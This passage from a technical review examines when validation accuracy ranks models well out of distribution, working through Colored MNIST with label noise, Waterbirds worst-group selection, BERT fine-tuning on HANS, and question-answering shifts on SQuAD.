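| Shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Colour | 90 | 80 | 85 | 10 |

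A model can't beat 85% on new source images by combining shape and colour. The two disagree in about a third of source images, and colour is right in 65% of those cases, so the most accurate classifier possible on source data always follows colour, however many images it trains on. A developer choosing between a colour model and a shape model would pick the colour model, with a regret of 65 points. Judging each model by its worse training domain wouldn't change the choice, because the colour model's 80% still beats the shape model's 75%.

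Real networks come close to this. The ERM networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained averaged 17.1% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 73.0% for networks trained on grey images. Every method that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested scored about 10% in that domain when they selected models by ID validation accuracy.

### A model that mixes two features

Most networks rely partly on shape and partly on colour. As an illustration, suppose a model follows the spurious feature on a randomly chosen fraction $w$ of inputs and the core feature on the rest. Let $p$ be its accuracy when it follows the core feature, which is the same in both distributions. Let $s$ and $t$ be its accuracies when it follows the spurious feature, ID and OOD respectively. Then

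$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = p + w(s-p), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = p + w(t-p).$$

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar abstraction, in which an image is two bits, one for shape and one for colour. This abstraction leaves out how a network processes the image, including whether colour is easier for it to learn than shape.

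If the candidates differ only in $w$, they all lie on a straight line with slope

$$\frac{t-p}{s-p} = \frac{10-75}{85-75} = -6.5.$$

| $w$ | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 77.5 | 58.8 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 42.5 |
| 0.75 | 82.5 | 26.3 |
| 1 | 85 | 10 |

Target accuracy falls by 6.5 points for each point gained in validation accuracy. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are both −1, so a developer who selects by validation accuracy always picks the candidate with the lowest target accuracy in the pool.

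### The role of the 25% label noise

The slope is negative only if $p$ lies between $t$ and $s$, meaning that the spurious feature predicts the label better than the core feature on source data and worse on target data. Label noise causes this in Colored MNIST. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly, and relying on colour would lower accuracy on both source and target data. In the next table, the colour rates stay fixed and only the share of flipped labels changes.

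| Labels flipped | Accuracy from shape | ID accuracy from colour | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 85 | 6 |
| 10% | 90 | 85 | 16 |
| 15% | 85 | 85 | vertical |
| 20% | 80 | 85 | −14 |
| 25% | 75 | 85 | −6.5 |

With 15% label noise, reliance on colour has no effect on validation accuracy but can lower OOD accuracy from 85% to 10%. Plotting OOD accuracy against validation accuracy then gives a vertical line, like the ones Wenzel and colleagues saw on Camelyon17 and SVIRO. The same spurious feature can therefore produce either a falling trend or underspecification, depending on how well the core feature predicts the source labels.

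The order of the steps in the construction also matters. Suppose someone coloured the digits based on the correct labels and then flipped 25% of the labels in every domain. The flips would then lower the accuracy of both features. Shape would still give 75%, but colour would give 67.5% ID and 30% OOD, and the slope would be +6, the same as with no label noise. In this illustration, labelling mistakes can reverse the ranking if they agree with the spurious feature, but random mistakes don't reverse it at any rate below 50%.

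Such mistakes could arise if annotators judged difficult pictures by their background, and fairly few are enough to make the spurious feature score higher than the core feature. Suppose the core feature is always right, the spurious feature is right for 90% of the source examples, and annotators mislabel 60% of the other 10%. Then 6% of all labels are wrong, and on source data the core feature scores 94% and the spurious feature 96%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test of this kind for training methods, with up to 60% of labels corrupted in the minority groups and none elsewhere. It also tests them with noise that affects all groups equally, which is the more common test.

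### When candidates also differ in skill

Real candidates differ in $p$ as well as in $w$, since some networks are simply better at reading digits. A small change $dp$ moves both accuracies by $(1-w)\,dp$. A small change $dw$ moves ID accuracy by $(s-p)\,dw$ and OOD accuracy by $(t-p)\,dw$. If $p$ and $w$ vary independently across the pool, then to first order

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}, \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx (1-w)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p) + (s-p)(t-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(w),$$

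with $w$ and $p$ at their means. The first term can't be negative, so differences in general skill push the correlation up. On Colored MNIST the second term is negative, so differences in reliance on colour push it down.

Suppose $p$ averages 65% across a pool of models, and $w$ averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the pool runs from poor classifiers to good ones, so that $p$ has a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is about 0.53. If the developer compares only models of similar skill, so that $p$ has a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is about −0.87. The correlation changes sign when the standard deviation of $p$ is about 4 points.

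Unlike the narrow weight bands in the example of the diabetic adults, a narrow range of skill can turn a positive correlation negative, because a second source of variation then dominates and moves in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in opposite directions. A study of a wide pool of models could therefore find a positive correlation on the same data where a developer's shortlist of well-tuned models shows a negative one.

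The independence assumption may be too pessimistic. If the networks that recognise shapes best also rely on colour least, the covariance on Colored MNIST gains another positive term, and validation accuracy ranks the models better than the formula suggests.

### Penalizing features that vary between domains

In *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ye and colleagues plotted validation accuracy against OOD accuracy for models trained on Colored MNIST and found a negative relation. They give no correlation coefficient, so it isn't clear how closely real networks follow the line in the illustration.

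Validation accuracy pooled over both training domains doesn't show that colour predicts the label better in one domain than in the other. Ye and colleagues based a selection rule on such differences. For each feature and each label, they compare the feature's distribution in every pair of domains by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The largest of these distances is the feature's variation. In one training domain, 90% of the images labelled 1 are red, compared with 80% in the other, so colour has a variation of 0.1. With the test domain included, its variation is 0.8. Shape has a variation of 0 in both cases.

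Their theory assumes that a feature that predicts the label and is stable across the training domains will also be fairly stable elsewhere. An "expansion function" limits how much the feature's variation can grow when unseen domains are added to the training domains, and on these three domains it multiplies the variation by eight. Under this assumption, they prove an upper bound on how much higher a model's loss can be in its worst domain overall than in its worst training domain. The bound shrinks to zero as the variation of the model's features approaches zero. The assumption fails in their example of red and blue backgrounds, because the background has zero variation across the training domains but nonzero variation when unseen domains are included.

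Ye and colleagues measured about two million features from networks trained on Office-Home to see whether the assumption is realistic. Some features were almost perfectly stable across the training domains but varied a lot once the target was included. After removing the features that were barely informative about the label, they could find an expansion function for the rest. This supports the theory, but a developer couldn't repeat the check without labelled target data.

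The rule chooses the model $f$ with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) - r_0 V(f),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is validation accuracy and $V$ is the average variation of the network's 2,048 features across the training domains. The theorem uses the largest variation of any weighted combination of features, so the average is a practical shortcut. Ye and colleagues say that the right $r_0$ depends on the unknown expansion function. They estimate it by taking the models whose validation accuracy is within 10 points of the best and dividing the standard deviation of their accuracies by the standard deviation of their variations.

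The rule was tested on three image datasets with four domains each, using each domain in turn as the target. For every target, 200 ResNet-50 networks were trained with ERM and four other methods, varying the learning rate, training length and strength of each method's penalty. The table shows the average OOD accuracy of the selected models.

| Dataset | Selected by validation accuracy | Selected by the new rule | Gain |
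|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91 | 86.57 | 1.66 |
| Office-Home | 67.09 | 68.09 | 1.00 |
| VLCS | 75.69 | 76.32 | 0.63 |

The new rule did better on nine of the twelve targets and worse on one. On the other two, both rules chose the same model. More than half of the total gain comes from two targets, the paintings in PACS (3.5 points) and the art images in Office-Home (3.9 points). Each result depends on a single selected model, so some of the gain could be luck. One would expect small gains on Office-Home anyway, because Wenzel and colleagues found that validation accuracy already ranks models well there.

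A better rule would help most on Colored MNIST, but how $r_0$ is estimated causes a problem there. In the illustration above, when models differ only in $w$, validation accuracy and variation both rise in proportion to $w$. Scaling the penalty so that both terms have the same spread then makes them cancel exactly, and every model gets the same score. In real networks, accuracy and variation won't be perfectly related, so the rule can still distinguish some models. A larger $r_0$ would favour the models that use shape, but the developer would need a reason from outside the data to choose one.

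*A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar rule on the reversed colour domain. The rule adds a penalty to the validation loss for differences between the training domains in the network's feature space, with weights of 0.8 on the loss and 0.2 on the penalty. It also excludes the saved versions of each network with the lowest validation losses, since those may rely most on unstable features. Across 12 training methods, the rule raised the average OOD accuracy of the selected models from 10.2% to 11.4%. The best reached 15.6%, while guessing would give 50%. Either very few candidates ignored colour or the rule couldn't find them. Averaged over the same methods, the rule lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on PACS and raised it by 0.5 points on VLCS.

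### Memorized label noise

Random labelling mistakes, which left the ranking intact in the illustration, can still reverse it if networks memorize them. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed this on their own version of Colored MNIST. Colour matches the label in 35% of images in one training domain, 70% in the other and 10% at test time. They trained small networks of different widths until each fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and then tested them on correctly labelled images. Networks with higher ID accuracy had higher OOD accuracy when there was little label noise, but lower OOD accuracy when there was more.

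The two-feature formula doesn't predict this fall. If the two training domains are the same size, colour matches the label in only 52.5% of the training images, so relying on colour should lower ID accuracy too.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute the result to how a network fits wrong labels. The shape of the digit doesn't match the label, so the network must use nuisance features, which are details of that particular image that have nothing to do with the task. On new source images the effects of these features mostly average out, but a shift that moves many of them in an unfavourable direction can lower accuracy a lot.

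They demonstrate this with linear classifiers on simulated data with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, each with a variance of 0.1. The shift moves each nuisance feature by 0.25 against the sign of the classifier's weight. Suppose a classifier gives 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.1 each. On source data, these features add a random error to its score with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Under the shift, they also lower every score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5. The useful feature is around 1 for a typical positive example, so the classifier gets that example wrong unless it gives the useful feature a weight above 2.5.

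Their theorem makes this general. Take a positive example that the classifier gets right with a score of at most $C$. Let $k$ be the number of nuisance features with non-zero weight, $\tau$ and $M$ the smallest and largest sizes of those weights, $\sigma$ the spread of the shift in each feature and $\gamma$ a measure of how directly the shift opposes the weights. If $C$ is at most $k\tau\gamma$, the shift makes the classifier get the example wrong with probability at least

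$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

The more nuisance features a classifier uses, the closer this probability gets to 1. In the simulation, with 20% of the labels flipped, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because a larger set contains more wrong labels and the classifiers used more nuisance features to fit them. With correct labels, more data improved both.

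The simulation's weak point is that Sanyal and colleagues chose the direction of the shift after training, to oppose each classifier's own weights, whereas Miller and colleagues' theorem assumes that the shift is independent of the model. When Sanyal and colleagues varied the angle between the shift and the direction most harmful to the classifier, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related below 45 degrees and became more positively related towards 90 degrees. A random direction in 300 dimensions is usually within a few degrees of 90. The simulation therefore shows that memorized noise can reverse the ranking, but it probably wouldn't under a shift unrelated to the models.

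The ranking could reverse because all the models have learned a spurious feature, and an experiment on satellite images is consistent with this. Sanyal and colleagues used five classes of object, arranged the training data so that 90% of the images followed a fixed pairing of class and world region, and added label noise with a probability of 50%. They then fine-tuned about 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay, and tested them on ordinary satellite images from later years.

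Among the networks that fitted every noisy label, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. With correct labels and the same pairing of class and region, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy. With noisy labels but no pairing, the two had almost no correlation, so the reversal needed both the noise and the spurious feature. Few real datasets have labels this noisy. On the full set of satellite images without added noise, Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect positive linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy.

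When early stopping, stronger regularization or a smaller width kept networks from fitting all the noisy labels, ID and OOD accuracy were still positively related, though less strongly than with correct labels. A developer who suspects many labelling mistakes can therefore make validation accuracy a better guide to OOD accuracy by keeping training accuracy below 100%. This wouldn't be enough on the original Colored MNIST, because even a network that memorizes nothing can predict the source labels better from colour than from digit shape.

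## Waterbirds and other data with rare groups

On Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label flips in the test domain. In a milder shift, the target has the same kinds of pictures as the source, but in different proportions. The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset whose makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The model has to tell water birds from land birds, and most training pictures show a bird on the background that matches its habitat.

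Bird type and background define four groups. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) list 3,498 and 1,057 training pictures in the two groups where bird and background match, and 184 and 56 in the two where they don't. A model that used only the background could therefore classify 95% of the training pictures correctly. The usual target measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. It doesn't depend on how common each group is in the test set.

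ID accuracy does depend on this. If $r_g$ is group $g$'s share of the source data and $a_g$ the model's accuracy on that group, then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = \sum_g r_g\,a_g.$$

The smallest group makes up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training data, so a model that got every picture in that group wrong would lose only 1.2 points of ID accuracy. The table shows how many pictures each of two invented models gets right on a validation set of 1,000 pictures with the same group proportions.

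| Group | Pictures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common bird type, matching background | 730 | 701 (96.0%) | 723 (99.0%) |
| Rarer bird type, matching background | 220 | 205 (93.2%) | 213 (96.8%) |
| Common bird type, other background | 38 | 30 (78.9%) | 24 (63.2%) |
| Rarer bird type, other background | 12 | 9 (75.0%) | 6 (50.0%) |
| All | 1,000 | 945 (94.5%) | 966 (96.6%) |

Model B gets 30 more of the matching pictures right and 9 fewer of the others. The developer picks it because its average accuracy is 2.1 points higher, but its worst-group accuracy is 25 points lower.

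### The best epoch on each measure

Teney and colleagues found this conflict in real training runs on Waterbirds. They started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and either froze it and trained a linear classifier on its features or fine-tuned the network itself. They compared ERM with methods that rebalance the training data, blend pairs of training images or correct for changes in class frequency. They repeated every run with ten seeds and plotted the model's accuracies after every epoch.

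Worst-group accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose, for both frozen and fine-tuned networks. With frozen features, the plot covers about 10 points of ID accuracy (87% to 97%) and 36 points of worst-group accuracy (52% to 88%). Teney and colleagues also marked the epoch with the highest ID accuracy and the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy in each run.

The mix of methods probably explains part of this pattern. Some methods balance the groups during training, which should lower accuracy on the common groups and raise it on the rare ones. A developer who uses only ERM might see a weaker trend, but would still have to choose when to stop training.

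Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measured how much that choice lowers worst-group accuracy for a wide range of training methods. On Waterbirds, they compared stopping at the epoch with the highest overall validation accuracy to an oracle that stops at the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. Worst-group accuracy was 7.2 points lower on average when overall validation accuracy chose the epoch. The standard deviation was 11.7 points, so the drop must have been far larger in some runs than in others.

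### Accuracy on common and rare subpopulations

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem across models rather than epochs. For each of six image datasets, they trained 500 models with ERM, one for each combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. They divided each dataset into a common and a rare subpopulation and plotted each model's accuracy on one against its accuracy on the other.

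In three of the datasets, including a version of Waterbirds, the subpopulation was correlated with the label, and the models lay close to a curve that Liang and colleagues call a "moon shape". Up to a turning point, models with higher accuracy on the common subpopulation had lower accuracy on the rare one. Past that point, the two accuracies rose together. In the other three datasets, one subpopulation was rare but unrelated to the label, and the curve was much flatter. The probit transform turned the flatter curve into a straight line, as on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it didn't straighten the moon shape.

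Liang and colleagues then varied the correlation directly, using CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, birds, cars and horses. The models had to predict whether the object moves by air or on land. Every training set had 10,000 pictures, half from each class, with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. Only the strength of the correlation between "vehicle" and "air" changed. The curve bent more as the correlation grew stronger. The moon shape also appeared among models trained for the same number of epochs and among those trained with three methods designed for distribution shift.

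How much this matters for selection depends on the slope of the curve. Suppose the source data are 90% common and 10% rare, and the target is half and half. If $M$ is accuracy on the common subpopulation and $m$ accuracy on the rare one,

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = 0.5M + 0.5m.$$

If $m$ falls by less than 1 point for each point that $M$ gains, validation and target accuracy both rise. If it falls by more than 9 points, both drop. If it falls by between 1 and 9 points, validation accuracy rises while target accuracy drops, so validation accuracy ranks models wrongly only on that part of the curve's falling stretch. A developer can rely on validation accuracy if all the good candidates lie past the turning point.

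This looks more hopeful than Teney and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, but the two studies measured different things. Liang and colleagues split Waterbirds by background alone, with water as the common subpopulation and land as the rare one, so each subpopulation includes both birds that match their background and birds that don't. They also used a weaker correlation, with 80% of each bird type on its matching background. Worst-group accuracy is a stricter measure because good results on matching birds can't make up for bad results on the others.

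### Why the relation bends

Liang and colleagues reproduced the moon shape with simulated data and simple linear classifiers. Each example has very noisy core features and much cleaner spurious features, which agree with the label only in the majority group. A likely explanation for the curve is that a classifier picks up the spurious features first, which helps in the majority group and hurts in the minority group. It then improves on both as it learns to use the core features. However, fully trained classifiers in the simulation all ended up near 100% accuracy on both groups, whereas fully trained networks on real pictures were still spread along the curve.

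Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the gap between the two accuracies. Let $Y$ be the class (1 or 0), and let $Z$ be 1 for the common subpopulation and 0 for the rare one. TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on classes 1 and 0. If the picture gives no information about the subpopulation beyond what the class already gives, the proof leads to

$$|M - m| = \left|P(Y{=}1\mid Z{=}1) - P(Y{=}1\mid Z{=}0)\right|\cdot\left|\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{TNR}\right|.$$

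For example, suppose class 1 makes up 90% of the common subpopulation and 10% of the rare one. A model that is 95% accurate on class 1 and 75% accurate on class 0 gets 93% on the common subpopulation and 77% on the rare one, a gap of 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. A model that is 85% accurate on both classes has no gap.

Moving a classifier's threshold raises its accuracy on one class and lowers it on the other, at a rate that changes as the threshold moves. Liang and colleagues suggest that this could make the relation between $M$ and $m$ nonlinear. They call this account simplified, since different models needn't trade off the two classes along the same curve. The theorem's assumption is a more serious problem, because the background is visible in Waterbirds and so the image contains a lot of information about the subpopulation that the class doesn't. The theorem covers models that do better on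 one class than the other, but not models that use the background.

It does suggest a selection rule, however. If unequal class accuracies cause the gap, a developer can reduce it by choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the class it handles worst. Measuring this requires only the ordinary labels, while measuring worst-group accuracy also requires a record of the background in every validation picture.

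### What group labels are worth

Idrissi and colleagues measured what happens when a developer has no group labels for validation and selects models by average accuracy instead. They compared seven training methods on Waterbirds, two text datasets and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training pictures show blond men. For each method and dataset, they ran 50 random hyperparameter settings five times each. They then chose the setting and epoch twice, once by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once by average accuracy.

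The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test sets, averaged over the four datasets. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, and group DRO gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss.

| Training method | Uses group labels in training | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
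| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Classes reweighted | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Classes cut to equal size | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Groups reweighted | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Groups cut to equal size | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Every method lost between 10.4 and 24.4 points when models were selected by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. The weakest method selected by worst-group accuracy beat the strongest one selected by average accuracy. Replacing ERM with group DRO gained 7 points when both were selected by worst-group accuracy, less than the 15.6 points ERM lost when it was selected by average accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection and much less for training. A developer who can label only a few thousand images by group should therefore start with the validation set.

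### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

Without group labels, models can be selected by worst-class accuracy instead of average accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and compared 14 rules for deciding when to stop training, none of which uses group labels. Averaged over the datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave worst-group accuracy 10.2 points below the oracle's. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy reduced the gap to 2.4 points, the smallest of any rule.

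The next table gives the losses for the eight datasets with two classes, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Task | Share of rarer class | Loss, overall accuracy | Loss, worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Any disease on a chest X-ray | 10% | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes | Death, predicted from clinical notes | 10% | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | 15% | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | 18% | 13.7 | 3.2 |
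| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia, X-rays from two hospitals | 2% | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type | 23% | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Any disease on a chest X-ray | 40% | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 44% | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Selecting models by overall accuracy works worst where one class is rare, because a model can then score well while often missing that class. Selecting by worst-class accuracy corrects this. On MetaShift, where the classes are nearly the same size, the two rules perform about equally well.

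CXRMultisite is the exception. By design, 90% of its pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of its healthy patients from the other. A model could therefore classify most of the X-rays in each class by hospital, and accuracy on a whole class mainly reflects those X-rays. The smallest group has 574 of the 338,134 training images, too few to affect its class's accuracy much.

The invented Waterbirds models show the same weakness. Model A's worst-class accuracy is 92.2% and model B's is 94.4%, so selecting by worst-class accuracy also favors B. If half the validation images of each bird type had the other background, model A would score 84.1% and model B 73.4%, which would favor A. How well worst-class accuracy ranks the same candidates therefore depends on how many mismatched examples the validation set contains.

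Yang and colleagues also tested choosing hyperparameters by worst-class accuracy. On average, the models chosen this way had a worst-group accuracy less than 2 points below that of models chosen with group labels. Idrissi and colleagues found a much larger loss when choosing by average accuracy, although the two studies used different datasets and methods.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest value for any class. A model can miss fewer sick patients by calling more people sick, but this lowers its precision. A hospital that has to follow up every false alarm may reasonably prefer a model with lower worst-group accuracy and higher precision.

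### Too few rare examples to rank models

Even with group labels, a developer needs enough rare examples to measure accuracy on them. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) argue that earlier evaluations, including the one in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, often made selection too easy by using validation sets with many rare-group examples. The small loss from selecting models by worst-class accuracy on Waterbirds may therefore be an underestimate.

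Delzer and Bender compared methods for correcting models that rely on spurious features, using small datasets in which the spurious correlation was very strong and also held in the validation data. They chose the number of training epochs by average group accuracy, which weights every group equally regardless of size. They conclude that the validation sets had too few rare examples for reliable model selection or hyperparameter tuning.

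The smallest group in the invented validation set has 12 pictures, which is too few to compare models reliably. If two models truly get 75% and 65% of such pictures right and make their mistakes independently, accuracy on 12 pictures will rank them in the wrong order about 22% of the time and tie them another 15%. The developer needs 75 pictures from that group to bring the standard error of a 75% accuracy down to 5 percentage points. A random validation sample with Waterbirds' training proportions would have to contain about 6,400 pictures to include that many. Deliberately collecting 75 pictures of the rare combination would take far less work, but the developer has to know which combination to look for.

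Delzer and Bender describe feedback accuracy, a score that needs no group labels. An algorithm changes each picture slightly until the model changes its answer, and a human expert judges whether the altered picture really shows the other class. Feedback accuracy is the share of pictures for which the expert agrees with the model's new answer. If a model switches from "land bird" to "water bird" when only the background changes, the expert will disagree and the model's score will drop. Unlike worst-group accuracy, feedback accuracy can work when the validation set contains no mismatched birds, but someone has to inspect altered pictures for every candidate model.

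## Language models fine-tuned on the same data

Models can use shortcuts in text too, just as they can use a water background to recognize a water bird. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI, a large dataset for this task, pairs the premise "Finally she turned back to him" with the hypothesis "She turned to him". The right answer is entailment, but a model could get it without using any grammar, by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

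HANS is a test set built to catch such models. One of its premises is "The doctor was paid by the actor", with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise doesn't entail it. HANS targets three shortcuts of this kind, and for each it has one category of examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and another where it gives the wrong one.

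### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of it on MNLI. The copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

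| Test examples | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held out | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, hypothesis reuses the premise's words, no entailment | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| HANS, hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, no entailment | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise, no entailment | 3 | 24 | 13 |

Every copy scored at least 93% where the shortcuts give the right answer. Within the first HANS category in the table, accuracy had the widest range, from 4% to 76%, on pairs with a prepositional phrase, such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" and "The artists saw the manager". It ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

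Much of the small spread on MNLI could be sampling error. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the 9,815 held-out examples. If all the copies were equally accurate, that much disagreement could spread their scores over as much as 0.9 points by chance. The actual spread was 1.2 points. Choosing a copy by validation accuracy may therefore be little better than choosing at random. A randomly chosen copy would score 28% on average on the most variable HANS category, 27 points below the best copy. McCoy and colleagues don't report how MNLI and HANS scores correlate across the copies, so validation accuracy may have helped a little.

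If the six categories in HANS count equally, going from 5% to 55% in one of them raises overall accuracy by only about 8 points. Even the best copy's accuracy in that category was barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

As with the tissue slides, this is underspecification, meaning that the training data don't determine how a model handles sentences that break the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many equally good solutions and that chance decides which. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The copies that did relatively well on word-overlap examples and those that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

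Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed can be hard to rank even without distribution shift. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller size, the 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average by only 0.09 points on a test set from the same source. Test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points. True accuracy varied more for the larger size, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points, so validation scores predicted test scores better.

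### Question answering

Results on question answering look much more like those on ImageNet. In SQuAD, a model selects the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question about it. The usual score, F1, measures how much those words overlap with people's answers.

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made four new test sets by following SQuAD's original procedure as closely as they could. One used Wikipedia, like SQuAD, and the others used newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, including BERT and some older designs. The last column of the table converts $R^2$ into the share of model pairs that rank in the same order on both test sets, assuming normally distributed scores.

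| Source of the new passages | Average drop in F1 | Slope | $R^2$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 97% |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 89% |

The models' scores drop sharply on Reddit and Amazon, and harder text doesn't seem to explain why. When the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, their F1 was only about 3 points lower on those two sources. Despite these drops, the models' ranking stayed largely the same, and each point gained on SQuAD came with a gain of more than a point on the Amazon reviews.

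The models in this pool have a very wide range of scores, with the best more than 40 points above the baseline published with SQuAD in 2016. If the range were a tenth as wide and the scatter stayed the same, the $R^2$ would fall from 0.89 to about 0.07, and only 59% of pairs of models would be in the same order in and out of distribution. A developer comparing five versions of one model therefore can't expect rankings as reliable as those in the table.

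Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended the comparison to 15 other question-answering datasets and over 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. Models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD followed one rising trend, regardless of architecture. Neither methods that train only a small share of the parameters nor two methods meant to improve robustness moved models off the trend.

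Two of the 15 datasets had trends of a different shape. On SearchQA, which uses quiz-show questions, the trend was flatter, so a given difference between models on SQuAD corresponded to a smaller difference there. On DROP, which requires arithmetic and other reasoning about a passage, scores rose quickly once models passed an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD.

Models that hadn't been fine-tuned lay well above the trend for fine-tuned models. Some were given no examples, and others used in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples and the weights stay fixed. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Near the top of the range, a fine-tuned model that leads an in-context one by 5 points on SQuAD would therefore probably do worse on the other datasets. CLIP similarly lies above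 the trend for ordinary ImageNet networks.

### Why HANS and the new SQuAD sets differ

The new SQuAD sets change the topic and style of the passages but not the way people wrote the questions. Most of what helps a model find an answer in an encyclopedia article should also help it find one in a product review. HANS uses simple sentences about doctors and lawyers, but changes how word overlap relates to the label. In the terms used for images, the SQuAD sets probably involve mostly diversity shift, and HANS involves correlation shift. If sentences that break the word-overlap shortcut are as rare in MNLI as mismatched birds are in Waterbirds, they also have little effect on validation accuracy.

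The studies also compared different sets of models. McCoy and colleagues varied only the seed, while the question-answering studies compared models of very different quality, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa Large, a successor to BERT, with different seeds, the copies' robustness didn't differ substantially on average. Averaging over many datasets could hide differences on a single one, but they saw nothing like the range McCoy and colleagues found on HANS.

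Teney and colleagues point to a similar contrast in work by Gokhale and colleagues, who compared ways of modifying training data. Higher ID scores went with lower OOD scores on three inference benchmarks, but with higher OOD scores on question answering. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the inference benchmarks' more severe shifts. Severity alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the ranking on Amazon reviews stayed mostly the same despite an average drop of 17 points.

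### Five tasks with three shifts each

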